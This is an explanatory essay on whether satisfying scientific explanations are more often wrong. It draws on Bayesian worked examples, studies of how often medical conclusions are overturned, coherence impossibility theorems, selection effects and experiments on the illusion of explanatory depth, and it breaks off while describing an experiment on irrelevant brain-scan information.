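# Are satisfying scientific explanations more often wrong? The evidence on how often convincing theories are overturned

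## What the question means and what would answer it

For much of the nineteenth century, British doctors believed that most disease came from breathing air fouled by sewage, corpses or rotting vegetation (Halliday, *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, 2001). This miasma theory was wrong, yet, as the philosopher J. D. Trout wrote in *Start Making Sense* (2016), it could for a time give people the same sense of understanding that germ theory gives them now.

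A satisfying explanation gives people the feeling that they understand something, whether or not the explanation is true. A person can have this feeling, called the sense of understanding, without actually understanding, or the reverse. Whether the feeling is a sign of truth is a question in the philosophy of science, but psychologists and medical researchers have also produced relevant evidence. The question matters in practice because scientists use the feeling. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that scientists and laypeople alike treat it as a cue that an explanation is correct, and that people often stop looking for alternatives once they have it.

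Someone who suspects that satisfying explanations are "more often wrong" could mean any of these:

- Most satisfying explanations are wrong (the majority claim).
- Satisfying explanations are wrong more often than unsatisfying ones (the comparative claim).
- Satisfying explanations are wrong more often than the confidence they inspire would lead one to expect (the overconfidence claim).

Trout claims outright that people have had "more counterfeit than genuine experiences" of understanding, which is the majority claim, and he also makes the overconfidence claim. He doesn't quite make the comparative claim. He denies that the feeling of understanding correlates positively with accuracy, but if the two were simply uncorrelated, the feeling would be useless as evidence, not a sign that an explanation is wrong.

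Trout's historical support includes Ptolemy, who was sure that the Earth sat at the center of the universe, and the physician Galen, who traced melancholy to black bile. But Trout also lists people who felt the same satisfaction and were right: Darwin, who called his account of the origin of species "so satisfactory", and the physicist Jean Perrin, who thought the agreement between many separate measurements made the existence of molecules nearly certain. These cases show that an explanation can feel satisfying and be wrong. They can't show that most satisfying explanations are wrong without knowing roughly how many there have been in all, and they can't show that satisfying explanations are wrong more often than unsatisfying ones, because nobody has compared the two. The philosopher Henk de Regt, in *Discussion note* (2004), rejected Trout's argument and defended a pragmatic notion of understanding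 that does matter to knowledge.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The majority claim and the comparative claim sound close enough that evidence for one can pass for evidence for the other. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability theory for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes the difference exact. Write T for "the explanation is true" and S for "the explanation feels satisfying". P(T) is the probability that an explanation is true before anyone asks how it feels, and P(S | T) is the probability that it feels satisfying if it is true. Then:

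P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

The chance that a satisfying explanation is true equals the share of all explanations that are both true and satisfying, divided by the share that are satisfying, true or not.

Suppose that 10% of candidate explanations are true, and that 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones feel satisfying. Among 1,000 candidates the numbers fall out like this:

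| | Satisfying | Unsatisfying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| False | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Of the 350 satisfying explanations, 80 are true. That is 23%, more than double the 10% rate among all the explanations. The other 77% are wrong, so the majority claim holds, but the comparative claim fails because 97% of the unsatisfying explanations are wrong. These figures are invented and are not an estimate of anything in science.

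The comparative claim depends only on how readily true and false explanations satisfy. If 60% of false explanations satisfied and only 50% of true ones did, a satisfying explanation would have an 8.5% chance of being true, compared with 10% for the average candidate, and the feeling would be a mild warning sign. The majority claim also depends on P(T), the share of candidates that are true. With the original rates of 80% for true explanations and 30% for false ones, most satisfying explanations are true once P(T) passes about 27%. This is because fewer candidates are false, not because the feeling has become a better guide to which ones are true.

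Neither calculation tests the overconfidence claim, because the table doesn't show how confident people are. If the people who hold the 350 satisfying explanations give them, on average, a 23% chance of being true, their confidence is about right, even though most of the explanations are false. If they give them a 90% chance, they are far too confident. The match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out true is called calibration.

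Trout draws on an experiment by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977), who asked people about the most common causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that their answers were correct. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, or 99% confidence, they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Applied to answers instead of explanations, the overconfidence claim was therefore true in this experiment, but the other two claims were false, because people were mostly right and were right more often when they were surer.

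Extending the effect from answers to explanations requires an assumption, though. Trout sees no reason why answers to "why" questions should be exempt, which is plausible, but the subjects were judging facts about mortality, not theories. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), the philosopher Petri Ylikoski makes a similar extension more cautiously. He says that ordinary people overestimate how deeply they understand things, and that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists do too.

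### A rate of what, and by when

The 10% in the example is a base rate, the share of cases in a defined group that have some property. Here the property is being wrong, and the group, or reference class, is whatever set of explanations one decides to count. That choice can greatly change the base rate. Nearly all explanations will be false if the group includes every guess a researcher ever entertained, but the share will surely be lower if it includes only those that specialists accepted after years of testing. Any particular explanation belongs to many such groups, and its probability of being wrong can change with the group one puts it in. This is called the reference class problem, and Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it is a problem for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

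Trout concedes that the sense of understanding seems to be a guide to truth where people already have a good theory of the subject. If he is right, a single rate for all of science would combine fields where the feeling is informative with fields where it is close to worthless.

The answer also depends on what counts as "wrong", as Newton's theory of gravity shows. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, drifts slowly around the Sun. *Classical Tests of General Relativity Part II* (2020) gives the observed drift as 574 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) and the drift predicted by Newton's law, from the pull of the other planets, as 531. General relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, accounts for the remaining 43. Over a century, in which Mercury goes around the Sun 415 times, Newton's law gets the direction of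 its orbit wrong by about 1/84 of a degree.

Strictly speaking, Newtonian mechanics is wrong. The philosopher Timothy Lyons put it on his 2002 list of successful but false theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces. The list also includes the theory of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off. The physicist Steven Weinberg had already objected to this sort of pairing in The New York Review of Books (1998). Physicists still use Newton's theory as a good approximation, which they can derive from the more accurate theory, and nobody uses phlogiston that way. Asimov (1989) made the same point about the shape of the Earth. People who thought it was a sphere were wrong, since it isn't a perfect one, but they were much less wrong than people who thought it was flat.

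A theory usually counts as overturned when scientists reject its central claims, and as refined when they keep those claims but correct them, limit their scope or absorb them into a wider theory. By that test, phlogiston was overturned and Newton's gravity looks refined. But Weinberg separates the "hard" part of a physical theory, mainly its equations, which lasts, from the "soft" part, which changes. The soft part is the picture of reality that physicists use to explain to themselves why the equations work. In Newton's case it changed a great deal, from a force acting between distant bodies to a curvature of space and time. This complicates the test, more so for satisfying explanations than for theories in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French physicist Pierre Duhem made a similar distinction in 1906, arguing that when a theory is replaced, its successor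 keeps much of its mathematical description but drops its account of underlying causes.

But the picture is presumably a large part of what gave people the feeling of understanding why planets move as they do. Someone who scores the equations will count Newton as a success, and someone who scores the explanation may count him as a failure, using the same history. (Newton might have declined to be counted at all. Weinberg takes his remark that he made no hypotheses to mean, at least in part, that he vouched for the predictions and not for the reality of the force.)

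A theory can also be incomplete without being false in what it covers. The Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, leaves out gravitation and has at least eighteen constants that physicists must set by measurement, as Weinberg noted. If incompleteness counts as error, almost every scientific explanation is wrong, and the error rate doesn't help anyone decide which explanations to trust.

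The question also needs a time limit, because no evidence could disprove a prediction that a theory will fail "eventually". Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, and a count made in 1850 would have classed it as not overturned. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859, as Will recalls in *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance* (2018), and Einstein's replacement came 228 years after Newton's book. The philosopher William Newton-Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested in 1981 that the record supports expecting any theory to turn out false "within, say 200 years". Newton's law outlasted that limit by 28 years, if the limit is taken literally and the law is counted as overturned only when it was replaced.

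A study of medical research shows how much the measured share of wrong conclusions can depend on definitions and dates. *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) examined the main conclusions of 474 articles on hepatitis and cirrhosis from 1945 to 1999. Liver specialists who did not know the date, author or journal sorted each conclusion into still true, obsolete but not false, or false. As of 2009, 60% were still true, 19% were obsolete and 21% were false. Counting obsolete conclusions as wrong raises the share from 21% to 40%.

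The share of conclusions overturned also depends on their age. After adjusting for how long each conclusion had been open to challenge, Poynard and colleagues estimated that 15% had become false or obsolete within 20 years and 48% within 40. The overall figure of 40% is lower than 48% because just over half the articles dated from 1980 or later and were not yet 40 years old. All these figures rely on a few specialists' opinions of what is true, which later specialists may revise.

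A count of overturned explanations that covers only a short period may make satisfying ones look more reliable than they are. Trout argues that overconfidence makes false beliefs last longer, partly because people stop examining what they think they understand. If so, errors in satisfying explanations take longer to find than errors in unsatisfying ones.

A direct test would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would collect explanations of a defined kind as scientists proposed them, record how satisfying people found each one and how confident they were, decide in advance what would count as overturned, and check the explanations after a fixed number of years. People would have to give their ratings before the outcome was known, because knowing it distorts their memory of earlier judgments. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the likelihood of various results of President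 Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall those estimates. Trout reports that after three to six months, 84% showed the bias: they tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to results they believed had happened, and lower odds to results they believed had not. Anyone who tries to judge today how convincing phlogiston was in 1770 faces the same bias, and has no original ratings to check against.

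### Findings and explanations

Most of the rates that researchers have measured are for findings rather than explanations. A finding is a claim that an effect exists, and an explanation is a claim about why it exists. A finding can stand while its explanation is disputed, as happened with Mercury. Le Verrier's discrepancy is a finding, and it has stood since 1859, but its explanation was still in dispute a century later. In the 1960s, Will writes, Robert Dicke and his collaborators claimed that the Sun was flattened enough to account for about 4 of the 43 arcseconds. That would have left about 39, the amount that a rival to Einstein's theory predicted. Both camps accepted the 43. Since the 1970s physicists have counted the drift as a precise confirmation of general relativity.

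The best-known pessimistic claim about modern research is about findings. John Ioannidis argued in 2005 that most published findings are false. *Minimizing Mistakes and Embracing Uncertainty* (2005), by the editors of the journal that published his argument, says he argued convincingly that many would turn out false, but points out that his calculations relied on assumptions about situations that researchers don't fully understand. The liver study is also mostly about findings. Of its 474 articles, 357 dealt with treatments or diagnostic tests, where the typical conclusion is that something works or doesn't.

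The share of findings that are wrong still sets a minimum for the share of their explanations that are wrong. An explanation of an effect that doesn't exist can't be correct, however good it sounds, and people supply such explanations easily. To show this, Trout suggests telling someone that psychologists have found that each bystander is more likely to help a person in trouble when more bystanders are present. The real result was the opposite, but the listener will probably explain the false one and call it obvious.

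The chance that an explanation of a single finding is right equals the chance that the effect is real, multiplied by the chance that the explanation is right if the effect is real. If 60% of findings in some field hold up, and researchers have the right explanation for half of those, then 30% of the explanations are right (these numbers are invented too). Explanations of single findings therefore fail at least as often as the findings do, and in this example 70% of the explanations fail compared with 40% of the findings. This calculation doesn't apply to a broad theory such as Newton's, which explains many findings and can survive the loss of one.

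## Whether coherence, simplicity and detail make an explanation more probable

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) distinguishes two senses of the "best" explanation. The "likeliest" is the one most probably correct, and the "loveliest" is the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. He illustrates the difference with an old example, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This explanation is almost certainly correct but gives very little understanding.

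A satisfying explanation is roughly one that people find lovely. According to Lipton, explanations are better when they cover more kinds of phenomena, are more precise, describe a mechanism, unify things that looked unrelated or simplify the overall picture. Philosophers call such features explanatory virtues. By Bayes' rule, a virtue is evidence of truth only if true explanations have it more often than false ones. Probability theory alone gives part of the answer for detail, simplicity and coherence (how well the parts of an account fit and support one another).

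### Detail

Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more probable. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Since P(B | A) can't exceed 1, P(A and B) can't exceed P(A).

Suppose a man falls ill after a wedding. There is a 40% chance that the food was to blame, and if it was, a 25% chance that it was the chicken. The chance that the chicken made him ill is 40% × 25%, or 10%. Suppose also that, if the chicken was to blame, there is a 30% chance that the caterer had left it in a warm van. The chance that the chicken made him ill and had been left in the van is then 3%. This version of the story is the least probable but the most satisfying, because it has both a cause and a mechanism. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found with their "Linda" problem that people often rate a detailed story like this as more probable than a shorter version of it.

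The more steps a causal explanation has, the less likely it is that all of them are right. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are, a five-step chain has a 59% chance of being entirely right and a ten-step chain has a 35% chance.

But the rule only compares a story with a shorter version of itself. It doesn't rank rival stories or stop evidence from favoring a detailed one. Lipton describes how Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, investigated childbed fever, which was killing women in his hospital. Almost all the cases came from the first of its two maternity wards. That counted against "epidemic influences" in the surrounding districts, which should have affected both wards. Semmelweis inferred that medical students were infecting women in the first ward because they came there straight from autopsies. Before any test, the added detail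 made this explanation less probable than the vague claim that something was wrong with the first ward. But it implied that the fever would decline if the students disinfected their hands, and it did. This result made the detailed explanation much more probable than rivals such as overcrowding, though it couldn't become more probable than the vague claim, which would be true if the detailed one were.

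### Simplicity

A flexible hypothesis has quantities that its supporters can adjust to fit many different results. It therefore has to spread its probability over all those results and can't assign much to any one. Statisticians measure this with the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis, averaged over every setting of its adjustable quantities, with each setting weighted by how plausible it was before the data were seen.

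Take two hypotheses about a coin. The simple one is that the coin is fair, with a 50% chance of heads. The flexible one is that it is bent, and that its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally plausible. Someone tosses it ten times:

| Number of heads | Probability if fair | Probability if bent, at the best-fitting setting | Probability if bent, averaged over all settings |
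|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 20.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 38.7% | 9.1% |

The last column is always 9.1% because the flexible hypothesis, that the coin is bent, gives each of the 11 possible counts, from no heads to ten, the same chance. If six heads come up, a bent coin with a 60% chance of heads fits the result better than a fair coin does. But nobody predicted 60% in advance, and averaged over every chance of heads it allows, the bent-coin hypothesis gave six heads a probability of only 9.1%, compared with 20.5% for the fair coin. If the two hypotheses seemed equally probable at the start, the probability that the coin is fair should now be 69%. If nine heads come up instead, it drops to 10%, so enough contrary evidence can overcome the advantage of simplicity.

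General relativity's fit with Mercury's orbit made the theory more probable because it had no adjustable quantity with which to produce the missing 43 arcseconds per century. A rival theory that could have produced any whole number from 1 to 100, all equally plausible, would have given 43 a probability of 1%. Ignoring measurement error, the match would favor general relativity over that rival by 100 to 1.

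But the size of the advantage depends on how widely the flexible hypothesis spreads its predictions, which is often a matter of judgment. If the bent coin's chance of heads had to lie between 50% and 70%, the average probability of six heads would be 23.4%, and the flexible hypothesis would have a slight advantage instead.

The calculation also gives no reason to think the simple hypothesis more probable before the data come in. By the conjunction rule, "the chance of heads is exactly 50%" can't be more probable than "the coin has some chance of heads", because the first is a special case of the second. The fair-coin hypothesis can be more probable only than a hypothesis that excludes it, such as "the coin is bent".

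People also find explanations simple for reasons unrelated to adjustable quantities. "It was fate" is three words, but it is compatible with any outcome, so the actual outcome barely makes it more probable. Lipton notes that philosophers have no agreed analysis of simplicity, and that some suspect the same explanation can be simple in one formulation and complex in another.

Scientists often prefer simple theories because they predict well, but a theory can predict well without being true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simpler theories fit existing data less well but often predict new data more accurately. One reason is that a complex model has more quantities to estimate, so when data are scarce, estimation errors can make even a true complex model predict worse than a false simple one. The simple model's advantage shrinks as data accumulate. Dubova, Chandramouli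 and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, conclude that more complex models are sometimes essential for scientific progress.

In some fields, the case for a simple explanation depends on facts about the subject. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held in 1903 that scientists should not explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. According to the encyclopedia's article, Morgan thought this followed from Darwin's theory of natural selection, although later psychologists treated it as a version of Ockham's razor, the general preference for simple explanations. If the reason is biological, it does not support preferring simple explanations in unrelated fields such as economics.

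### Coherence

When two strangers each tell the police that they saw the same man leave a house after a robbery, their agreement is strong evidence even if neither is very reliable. If both were mistaken, they would probably have named different men. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces much of the later work on coherence and probability to him.

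Suppose the man had a 10% chance of being guilty before anyone spoke, and each witness had a 60% chance of naming him if he was guilty and a 20% chance if he wasn't. Each report then triples the odds. One report raises the chance of guilt to 25%, two to 50%, three to 75% and four to 90%.

This only works if the witnesses are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the man was guilty, one witness's report would not help us predict another's. If the other witnesses merely repeat what the first told them, the chance stays at 25%, however many there are. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) write in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that receiving information from sources that act in unison is indistinguishable from receiving it from one.

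Each report must also be some evidence by itself. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that enough agreement could establish a story even if no single report had any credibility. Michael Huemer and later Erik Olsson proved that this is impossible if the reports are independent in the sense above. If each witness is as likely to name the man when he is innocent as when he is guilty, even a thousand such witnesses naming him would not change the probability that he is guilty.

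Perrin argued for molecules from the agreement of many separate measurements, which resembles the agreement of independent witnesses. The parts of a theory, however, often agree because one person chose them to fit together. That kind of coherence may be just as satisfying, but it is closer to the agreement of witnesses who have rehearsed their stories, which is weaker evidence.

#### Adding a claim that makes the others fit

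Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that the claims in an explanation are often no more likely to all be true when they fit together better. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) quotes their example. A detective has good evidence that a Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. She then finds evidence that the witness saw Dunnit's identical twin. Her beliefs now fit together better, but she has added one, and by the conjunction rule the larger set is less likely to be entirely true.

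Merricks accepts the arithmetic but thinks we should instead ask whether each belief is likely to be true, and the belief that Dunnit did it is more probable with the twin than without. Someone who cared only about avoiding any false belief would do best to believe almost nothing.

Luc Bovens and Olsson found a different gap in the argument in 2002. Klein and Warfield had compared the probabilities of the two sets without counting the evidence that came with the new claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of this problem, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These reports fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin.

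An example with invented numbers shows how the larger set can become more probable. Tweety is one of 100 animals in a zoo: 1 penguin, 1 other flightless bird, 48 flying birds, 48 flightless animals that aren't birds, and 2 bats. Each person independently has an 80% chance of making their report if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the chance that both are right is 7.7%. After Rick speaks, the chance that all three are right is 13.7%. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because Rick's report also raises the chance that Jane and Carl are both right, to 17.2%.

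A new assumption that removes a puzzle can therefore make the whole account more probable, if independent evidence supports it. If the detective had made up the twin to save her case, no new evidence would have offset the drop in probability from adding the claim.

#### The impossibility theorems

These replies left open whether greater coherence makes a set of claims more probable when other things are equal. Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence guarantees this if it depends only on the probabilities of the claims. In their main example, three independent and equally reliable sources each report a different claim. A source's reliability, r, is 1 minus the following ratio: the chance that it makes its report if the claim is false, divided by the chance that it does so if the claim is true. A worthless source has a reliability of 0, and one that never reports a falsehood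 has a reliability of 1. Write a₀ for the probability, before any reports, that none of the claims is false, a₁ for the probability that exactly one is, and so on. Once the reports are in, the probability that all three claims are true is:

a₀ / [a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + a₃(1 − r)³]

Bovens and Hartmann apply this to two sets of claims that start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true:

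| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false, before the reports | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports with reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All true, after reports with reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Reliable sources seldom make two mistakes at once, so at a reliability of 0.9 the main danger is a single false claim, which is less likely in Set 2. With less reliable sources, two false claims become a serious possibility, and Set 2 had a 70% chance of containing two. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely than the other to be true at some level of reliability.

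The theorem applies only to sets of at least three claims. When two pairs of claims have the same starting probability and equally reliable sources, the more coherent pair is also the more probable one, on every measure of coherence that existed when Bovens and Hartmann wrote. The theorem also assumes that we can always rank two sets by coherence. Bovens and Hartmann consider this its weakest assumption, since in complicated cases there may be no fact about which set fits together better.

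Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* gives a second proof, logically unrelated to the first. It needs only two independent witnesses who report the same claim and whose reliability is uncertain. Olsson keeps the initial probability that they are reliable fixed and varies how probable the claim was beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, any measure that gives different degrees of coherence in such cases will sometimes rank the less probable case as more coherent. Roughly, agreement on an improbable claim is a better sign that the witnesses are reliable, but the claim also started out less probable, and either effect can be larger.

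Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, changed his mind about his own earlier proof and defends coherence. He replaces the standard definition of independence with a weaker requirement that the second witness, given what the first reported, is more likely to report the claim if it is true than if it is false. He also interprets "no credibility alone" to mean that a report is worthless when the other witness fails to back it up. On those definitions, agreement can raise the probability of a claim even when neither report has credibility alone, although Huemer did not show that it must. The encyclopedia's objection is that this defense gives up definitions that work well throughout probability theory. Other defenders want to hold more things equal when comparing two sets. That makes it easier for coherence to track truth, but if they hold enough things equal, it will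 do so by definition.

Neither theorem rules out that more coherent sets of claims are usually more probable, and computer simulations suggest that they are. In Staffan Angere's simulations, as the encyclopedia describes them, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one on almost all the established measures of coherence. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, generated random sets of two to seven claims and tested whether coherence could distinguish sets that were entirely true from sets containing a falsehood. All four measures they tried did better than chance, but the averages across all the sets were roughly 0.7 or lower on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their simulations also gave each claim, true or false, a piece of true evidence in its favor. They included this condition because coherence alone can have nothing to do with truth, as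 in fairy tales, which they point out are highly coherent.

Whether favoring coherence helps also depends on the kind of error in the evidence. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulated agents who rejected new evidence whenever it would make their beliefs less coherent. This helped when much of the evidence was wrong at random and the agents' initial beliefs were fairly accurate. It generally hurt when some of the evidence was biased in one direction, and it could lead agents away from the truth while agents who accepted all the evidence moved toward it.

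Trpin and Justin give historical examples of physicists rightly and wrongly doubting measurements that conflicted with what they already accepted. In 2011 physicists doubted a measurement of neutrinos traveling faster than light because it clashed with relativity, and the result turned out to come from a faulty cable connection. But physicists also spent decades discounting good measurements of the electron's charge, partly because those measurements disagreed with the slightly wrong value that Robert Millikan had published in 1913.

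### Lipton's case for loveliness

Lipton argued that scientists judge how likely a hypothesis is to be true partly by its "loveliness", meaning how much it would explain if it were true. He thought that saying only that scientists choose the likeliest hypothesis would be like saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, which doesn't explain how they do it.

His first piece of evidence is that hypotheses that explain many observations accurately, or that specify a mechanism, also tend to have the best support. The opium example is an exception, but it doesn't weaken his case, because a scientist can accept both the dull explanation and a deeper one about molecules and nerves.

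A critic could reply that loveliness isn't what makes an explanation more probable. Precise predictions are less likely to succeed by luck, so they are stronger evidence when they do succeed. The coin example uses this reasoning, which doesn't depend on understanding. Lipton answered that rival accounts of scientific inference fit fewer cases than his own. He also thought that the match between loveliness and judged likeliness needed an explanation, which his account supplied. If scientists select hypotheses for being lovely, the match follows, much as natural selection explains why organisms suit their environments.

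This is a good argument about how scientists judge, but it doesn't show that they judge correctly, since the match would be just as close if their taste in explanations misled them. Lipton himself asked why anyone should suppose that ours is "the loveliest of all possible worlds". He replied that the success of every other method is just as mysterious, because of David Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify any inference from what people have observed to what they haven't. That may be a fair answer to a skeptic about all of science, but it doesn't help someone who already trusts evidence and wants to know whether loveliness adds anything to it. Woodward (2024), in *Inference to the Only Explanation*, rejects Lipton's view almost entirely. He regards finding explanations as a goal of science in its own right but denies, with one exception, that considering how well a hypothesis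 would explain things helps scientists find true ones.

### How selection can reverse the relation

If scientists select explanations partly for being satisfying, the satisfying explanations they select can be less reliable than the unsatisfying ones, even if the two kinds were equally reliable among the ideas they chose from.

Imagine 400 candidate ideas. Half are satisfying and half have strong evidence, and the two features are independent, so each combination occurs 100 times. Scientists accept an idea if it has at least one of the two:

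| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | 100 accepted | 100 accepted |
| Unsatisfying | 100 accepted | 100 rejected |

Among all the candidates, satisfying and unsatisfying ideas are equally likely to have strong evidence. But unsatisfying ideas are accepted only if they have strong evidence, so among the 300 accepted ideas, all of the unsatisfying ones have it, compared with half of the satisfying ones.

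Suppose also that 80% of ideas with strong evidence are true, as are 20% of those with weak evidence. Then 80% of the accepted unsatisfying ideas are true, compared with 50% of the accepted satisfying ones. Satisfying explanations would be wrong more often than unsatisfying ones among accepted ideas, but not among candidates.

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases one sees have been filtered by something related to what one is measuring. This form of it, known as Berkson's paradox, can even turn a positive relation into a negative one. If 60% of satisfying candidates and 40% of unsatisfying ones had strong evidence, satisfaction would be a useful sign of strong evidence among candidates. Among accepted ideas, however, 60% of the satisfying ones and 100% of the unsatisfying ones would have strong evidence.

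The result depends heavily on how scientists decide which ideas to accept. If they looked only at the evidence, every accepted idea would have strong evidence, and satisfaction would make no difference. It would also make no difference if they required ideas to be both satisfying and strongly supported, since they would accept no unsatisfying ideas. The effect appears when satisfaction can make up for weak evidence, even if scientists don't apply this as a strict rule. Suppose they accept 90% of ideas with both features, 50% of those with one and 10% of those with neither. Strong evidence would then support 64% of the accepted satisfying ideas and 83% of the accepted unsatisfying ones. But if they accept 90%, 30% and 10%, the figure is 75% for both groups, because strong evidence triples an idea's chance of acceptance whether or not it is satisfying.

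Finding out which of these rules scientists follow requires studying rejected ideas as well as accepted theories. A journal could have readers rate how satisfying each submitted manuscript's explanation is before the editors decide, and independent teams could later test a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected claims. If selection is responsible, satisfying claims should hold up at least as well as the others among all submissions, but worse than the others among accepted ones. Existing data on whether heavily cited or widely reported findings hold up can't settle this, because they cover only findings that had already been accepted.

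## Experiments on the feeling of understanding

Psychologists can come closer than historians to testing whether true explanations produce the feeling of understanding more readily than false ones. They can write the explanations themselves, change one feature at a time and ask people how satisfied they are. Their experiments show what produces the feeling and when it misleads people, but they don't give an error rate for science, since most participants were students or members of the public.

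### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. After trying to explain the items, they rated their understanding lower than at the start. The participants in the first experiment were 16 Yale graduate students, so a lack of education can't account for the result.

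Rozenblit and Keil also asked people to rate their knowledge of facts (the capitals of countries), procedures (how to cook pasta) and narratives (the plots of movies), and then had them produce what they claimed to know. Their ratings fell much less for facts and narratives than for mechanisms, and didn't fall for procedures. General overconfidence would presumably have affected all four, so something about explanations in particular seems to mislead people.

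Keil suggested four reasons, which Ylikoski summarizes:

- People who look at a device can see how some of its parts fit together, and they mistake what they can see for what they know.
- They confuse levels. Someone who knows that the brakes stop the car may feel that they also know how the brakes do it.
- An explanation has no obvious end point, so it is hard to tell whether one's own is complete.
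- People rarely have to explain how things work, so they rarely discover that they can't.

By contrast, someone who tries to name the capital of a country and can't will notice at once.

A fall in ratings compares two self-reports, so it doesn't measure how much people know. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested people's knowledge directly by asking them to pick the correct drawing of a bicycle. Some of the wrong drawings had the chain running around both wheels, which would make steering impossible. According to NPR Illinois (2015), more than a quarter of participants chose wrongly in one study and 43% in another. People who knew more about bicycles did better, but some still made mistakes.

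Part of the illusion may come from the wording of the question. "How well do you understand a zipper?" could mean "Do you know what it does?" or "Do you know what happens inside it?" Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, had 83 undergraduates rate their understanding of 15 objects and then explain a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Half were asked to rate their understanding in general, as in the original study, and half to rate how well they understood the physical workings. The second group's ratings fell much less after they tried to explain the objects, and for the air pump the drop disappeared. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* likewise suggests that people answer an easier question about use instead of a hard one about mechanism.

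However, clearer wording doesn't always remove the illusion. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants. In the second and third, the researchers told people before both ratings that "understanding" meant being able to describe each step and how it causes the next. Ratings still fell after people tried to explain something.

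Surprisingly, across the three experiments, explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained. Someone who had struggled to explain a zipper, for example, might then report knowing less about how snow forms. In the first experiment, participants rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. People often give higher ratings the first time they answer a question than the second, so the later experiments included a control group that explained nothing.

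If explaining a zipper makes people less confident that they understand snow, they seem to lose some confidence in their knowledge generally. The usual account of the illusion, that explaining something reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of it, is therefore incomplete. The size of the drop in confidence is a poor measure of how wrong someone was about a particular thing. The sense of understanding can also change when neither the explanation nor the evidence for it has changed.

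People who lose the feeling of understanding don't necessarily give up the belief that went with it. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013) reported that asking people to explain in detail how a policy would work lowered their sense of understanding and made their attitudes more moderate. Asking them to list reasons for their position did neither. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with about 1,000 people in total. The sense of understanding fell again, but attitudes stayed as extreme as before.

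These studies support a version of the overconfidence claim, that people think they understand mechanisms better than they do. The studies provide less evidence about whether people's explanations are false. Someone who says that a zipper closes because its teeth interlock is right, even if they don't know how the slider pushes the teeth together. The rating experiments mostly expose missing detail, although Lawson's participants also held false beliefs.

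### Irrelevant science

Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant information could make an explanation more satisfying. They wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation of this finding was that people have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when they judge what others know. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which just restates the finding. Each explanation also had a version with a logically irrelevant remark about brain scans.

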